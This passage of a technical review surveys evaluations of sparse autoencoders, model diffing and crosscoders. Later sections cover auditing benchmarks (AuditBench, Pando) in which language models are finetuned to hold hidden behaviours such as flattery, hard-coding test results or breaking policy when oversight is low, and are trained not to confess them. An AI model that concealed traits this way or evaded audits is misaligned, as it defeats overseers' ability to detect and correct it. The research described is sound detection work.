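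The soft-frozen decoder is a stronger challenge, but it isn't very random. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and 0.6 to a real feature perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space with over 2,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a direction that reached 0.6 would have learned a lot about the feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68, which is still high.

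Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Some of the remaining ties reveal little because the baselines had so little to match. On the other two layers tested, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, about what a method that changes nothing would get. The experiment does show that a high score means little on its own. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each metric. They present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs.

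### Activations made from known features

A more direct check is to build activations from features that the experimenter has chosen, then see whether an SAE finds them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do this without a language model. They start with 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Each artificial activation vector is

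$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if it is absent) and $b$ is a constant vector. To decide which features are present, the generator draws a set of correlated random numbers and compares each with a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. It then applies a hierarchy. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its parent "dog" is, and children of the same parent exclude one another. On average 34 features remain.

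The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score the SAEs on how closely their directions match true features, and on how reliably each latent is active when its feature is present and inactive otherwise. The second score is an F1 score, with a maximum of 1.

Matryoshka SAEs were the best on both scores despite poor reconstruction, as in SAEBench. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs used the overlap to fit the activations. Their reconstructions improved, but their match to the features got worse. A researcher working on a real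 language model, where the true features are unknown, would have seen only the better reconstruction.

The best Matryoshka SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The labels give the probes an advantage, but the probes' scores show that the activations contain the information. Every feature in this test is a single direction, as SAE designers usually assume, so the SAEs' failure can't be explained by features that take some other form. Success would be harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they relate to one another, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their settings may leave out important phenomena.

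Matryoshka SAEs did worse in other experiments with known features. Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 features of widely varying frequency into 100 dimensions. Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When the team trained the same architectures on SynthSAEBench data, Matryoshka SAEs were the worst of the four at recovering features. This team and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery, which may explain the conflicting results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had added a training term to keep Matryoshka latents in use, which helped most at low L0, so the design's lead may depend on how it is trained.

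### Three checks on SAEBench

Chanin, who worked on SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, used both to audit the metrics. The audit covers sparse probing, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability, RAVEL and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses its probe settings by cross-validation.

The first check is for noise. Chanin ran every metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If one run has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is estimated from only five runs, two SAEs with one run each must differ by at least about 2.78 times $s\sqrt{2}$, or $3.93s$, to pass a 95% test.

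| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (Disentangle) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the standard deviation is 0.021, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.021, or about 0.083. If one SAE scores 0.09 and another 0.16, the second looks almost twice as good, but the gap of 0.07 could easily be noise. With the 20 latents that Karvonen and colleagues focus on, the standard deviation is 0.016 and the threshold is about 0.063, which is more than the average score of 0.045. Their comparisons are more reliable than this suggests, because they trained each architecture at several sparsity levels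 and looked for consistent trends.

The second check tracks scores during training. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs and tested them at 28 points. TPP scores fell as training went on whenever the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test removed only ten latents. Taken at face value, these scores mean that training made the SAEs worse. This is possible, because longer training could spread a concept over more latents, which SCR and TPP are designed to penalise.

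Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three seeds, to test whether the metrics could detect the small differences that SAE designers usually study. The variants differed by more than chance on only seven of 34 scores: four measures of reconstruction, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL's Disentangle score. On SCR with ten latents, and also on TPP with 20, a different variant scored best for each seed.

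In the third and most convincing check, Chanin ran artificial versions of the tests on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench data, then compared each metric's ranking of the SAEs with a ranking by how well they matched the true features. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation for sparse probing was between 0.48 and 0.87 on most tasks with features the SAEs could be expected to learn. For TPP with ten latents, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so with 500, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with exactly the right directions and activations for 4,096 features. On SCR with ten latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

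Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong. The evidence against SCR is more mixed, because its correlation with the true features was still positive at 20 latents, the setting SAEBench emphasises. But in smaller tests on variants of the artificial data, its correlation at 10 latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, and nobody knows which variant is closest to a real model.

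The most reliable metric was sae-probes. It had very little noise and separated different architectures better than any other metric except reconstruction, though it did not separate the Matryoshka variants well. Probing accuracy can also be too close to its maximum to distinguish SAEs. In the artificial tests with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although some matched the true features much better than others.

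The audit leaves out absorption and unlearning, and its tests on artificial data can't cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, which require real text or a real model. The training experiments all use Gemma 2 2B, and three seeds are few for estimating variation. Chanin also notes that a metric could pass every check and still be wrong about real language models.

The Matryoshka result is therefore weaker than five wins out of eight suggests. Two of the wins are on SCR and TPP, and the one on sparse probing was marginal. The lead on RAVEL rests on a precise score, but a soft-frozen decoder can match it. Absorption is the best remaining evidence because the differences were large and the nested design gives a reason to expect them, but the test covers only the first letters of words.

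SAEs have also performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Chanin summarises two studies from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that plain logistic regression made better probes than SAE latents, even when labels were scarce or wrong. Wu and colleagues, in *AxBench*, found that prompting and a difference between average activations steered models better than SAEs did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on a safety-related probing task in 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority.

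## Finding planted changes in a model

Tracr and InterpBench provide known answers for small networks, and SynthSAEBench does so for artificial activations. In a third approach, researchers finetune an ordinary language model, training it further on a smaller dataset, to give it a trait they have chosen. They then test whether a method, or an AI agent using the method, can identify the trait. Because the answer key covers only the trait, a method can pass without explaining how the model produces it. But the models are realistic in size, and safety researchers need to find hidden traits in practice.

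### Reading the difference between two models

Researchers who also have the original model can narrow the search by model diffing, because they can ignore whatever the two models share.

A simple comparison is enough to find the planted change in a model finetuned on a single narrow subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and finetuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the finetuned model's and averaged the differences over all samples.

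They read the resulting vectors in two main ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts a vector into the model while it processes a prompt about repeating tokens, and records which tokens the model then predicts. For a model finetuned on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary" and "masterful". The second steers the finetuned model with the vector while it answers ordinary prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered baking model started writing about a method for baking cakes.

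The test covered 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game in which they hint at a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. An agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and steered answers, and in some runs could also send prompts to both models. It then described what the finetuning seemed to have taught. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For false facts, a 2 required the right topic, and higher grades required specific facts, such as the advice to bake at 450 degrees. Black-box agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts instead of the steered ones.

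| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues see this success as a warning that the test is too easy. They repeated part of it by comparing the finetuned model with the base model from before chat training, so the difference also included everything chat training had changed. The agents still did about as well. Chat training on its own left little or no readable trace, so a method that finds narrow finetuning may miss the changes that ordinary training makes.

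Their explanation is overfitting. All the finetuning documents share a subject, so the model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the finetuned model's activations along the difference vector with the original model's. This is an interchange intervention between two models instead of two inputs. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the finetuning documents. Two got better at predicting web text, and the third got slightly worse, but replacing its activations along other directions did similar harm.

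Mixing ordinary web text into the finetuning data makes the models more realistic. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 finetuning documents and added up to 80,000 web samples. Adding just 4,000 samples substantially weakened the traces of finetuning, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. But mixing can also weaken the planted trait. In the smallest Llama model, the traces fell to baseline at the first step, but the model also learned the false facts less well. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the trait, and do not rule out that narrow finetuning leaves other artefacts.

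These diluted models make a harder test, and comparing outputs works better on them than comparing activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, start from the change in each token's logit. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, this is

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit in the finetuned or the original model. At each position in a sample of web text, they list the 100 tokens with the largest increases, then count how often each token makes the list. A token that finetuning raises slightly almost everywhere will rank high, even if the model hardly ever outputs it.

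On baking models, this method found more relevant tokens than activation differences at every mixing ratio, and agents that used it got better grades. However, the comparison used only one small Qwen model and one subject. It also read the activation differences with the logit lens, which decodes middle-layer activations as if they came from the last layer. Minder and colleagues had found that the logit lens works less well than Patchscope.

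Kocher and colleagues also tested the method on a Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score outputs during training. The top tokens matched at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. But the team already had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. For an auditor without the list, "chocolate" would be only a clue. The method also needs only the models' output scores, so its success is not evidence that looking inside a model helps.

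### Crosscoders and false alarms

Finetuning can change several things at once, and an average difference runs them together. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that tries to separate them. It encodes both models' activations on the same text into one set of latents $z$, then reconstructs each model's activations with its own decoder:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}} = W_{\text{base}}\, z \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{ft}} = W_{\text{ft}}\, z$$

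Each latent $i$ therefore has two directions, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{ft}}$. Their relative length indicates which model the latent belongs to:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the latent. A value near 1 means only the finetuned model has it, and a value near 0 means only the original does.

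An experimenter can check this with synthetic data by choosing some directions for both models and a few for only one, generating pairs of activations from them, and training a crosscoder on the pairs. Latents for shared directions should have $R$ near 0.5, and latents for exclusive directions should have $R$ near 0 or 1. As with SynthSAEBench, good results might not carry over to real models.

Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow finetuning. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and training uses them for common features, because a small, rare change adds little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the latents for differences and add a loss term:

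$$L_\Delta = \lVert (x_{\text{ft}} - x_{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ is $z$ with the shared latents set to zero, so the reserved latents have to account for the difference between the models.

They report finding a latent tied to the planted trait in all ten finetuned models they tested, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. In one of the ten, the cat model, steering with the latent had weak and inconsistent effects on ordinary prompts. All ten are also narrow finetunes, which Minder and colleagues consider too easy.

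A method designed to pick up small differences might also report differences that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked for this by training their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For every reserved latent, $R$ stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, and no latent passed their other tests. This is a weak check, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder one would compare a model with a copy trained further on ordinary text. The team also reports a false-positive rate of 0% across the ten finetuned models, but by their definition this means only that they found at least one relevant latent in each, which measures misses rather than false positives.

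### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

An auditor may not have the original model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) test what an agent can learn from the finetuned model alone. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything that Anthropic researchers show it. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit its behaviour, using either weaker or stronger training. The two sources and two strengths of training give four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

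The investigator agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model, and in most runs it has one other tool. At the end it makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent prompts the model. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the "scaffolded" versions, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results. These are some of the overall success rates:

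| Tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The other white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, a second kind of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On conversation-trained models with the weaker training, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points below chat alone.

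Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, probably because continuing raw text resembles how these models learned their behaviour. On the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. A tool's ranking therefore depends heavily on how the builders planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which version is closest to a model that developed a hidden behaviour on its own.

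White-box tools did help in individual cases. One document-trained model was subtly hostile to AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with SAE latents, because they pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. It did better with activation oracles (14 runs) and with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion (15 runs each).

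Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the agent neglected useful tools, never using text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also followed up misleading output, such as the false confessions that models often produced when steered towards honesty. Finally, the agent struggled to turn evidence into the right guess. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

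AuditBench scores a tool and an agent together, so a stronger agent could change the ranking of tools. The answer key is also incomplete. In an earlier version, faulty training data caused many models to write the user's reply after their own. An agent that reported this unplanned behaviour would have got no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues later fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

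### Separating white-box evidence from better prompting

When an agent with a white-box tool succeeds, the tool may only have revealed something that a good prompt would have revealed too. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. Let $D$ be the examples of the model's behaviour that an auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the output of a white-box tool, and $Y$ the model's decision on a new input $X$. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach in predicting $Y$, then

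$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ is the information the tool provides about the decision beyond everything else the auditor knows. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can improve on the explanation.

Pando controls the explanation. Zhong and colleagues finetuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by following a randomly generated decision tree. One tree might have the model break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70. Each input has ten such fields, and the tree uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false rule based on other fields, and the rest had no training in explanation. An agent sees ten of a model's decisions, usually with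 the output of one tool, and has to predict 90 more. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
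| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanation of itself is truthful, it beats every white-box tool. Otherwise the best tools are gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each field, and RelP (relevance patching), a related method. The remaining tools don't reliably help, and circuit tracing scored up to 2.3 points lower than using no tool.

Gradients and RelP do better because they respond to whether a field is in the rule. This was the main influence on RelP's score for a field, whereas the logit lens score depended mostly on which field it was, regardless of the rule. Without explanations, RelP raised the agent's F1 score for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6% to 78.4%. The gain in accuracy is smaller because the agent also needs the thresholds, which are harder to recover.

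Even RelP's advantage may come partly from making up for a language model's poor use of the ten example decisions. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with those decisions and takes a vote among them. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, almost matching RelP in the last, although it had the advantage of being told that the rule is a decision tree. The task also favours tools that score the input's fields, and such tools might be less useful for finding something like a hidden loyalty.

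### Scoring differences without an answer key

When a company updates a model, nobody has a list of what changed. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that use only the two models' answers to the same 1,000 user prompts, not the models' internals. In the plain baseline, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the method then groups similar descriptions and summarises each group as a hypothesis. The SAE-based method runs the answers through a separate language model with an SAE and finds latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

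To score a hypothesis such as "model A uses more tables", a language model judges 500 new pairs of answers. The hypothesis's frequency $f$ is the share of pairs in which the judge sees the behaviour more strongly in one answer than in the other. Its accuracy $a$ is the share of those pairs in which that answer comes from the predicted model. An earlier metric is equivalent to $f(2a - 1)$, which gives the same score of 0.2 to a hypothesis that applies to 20% of pairs and is always right and to one that applies to every pair and is right 60% of the time. Kempf and colleagues report the two numbers separately. Language models also rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis is, and a fifth score is the share of hypotheses that hold up on the data they came from.

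Across three pairs of models, the methods were about equal on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the plain baseline's hypotheses were more abstract. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline's hypothesis was that the newer one uses tables to organise information, while the SAE-based method's was that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

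Two of the model pairs had a planted trait. Both methods found the risky financial advice in one, but neither detected that the other finetuned model assumed its user was a woman. This assumption never appeared in the model's answers to the test prompts, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it. The five scores don't reflect this miss because they rate only the differences a method reports.
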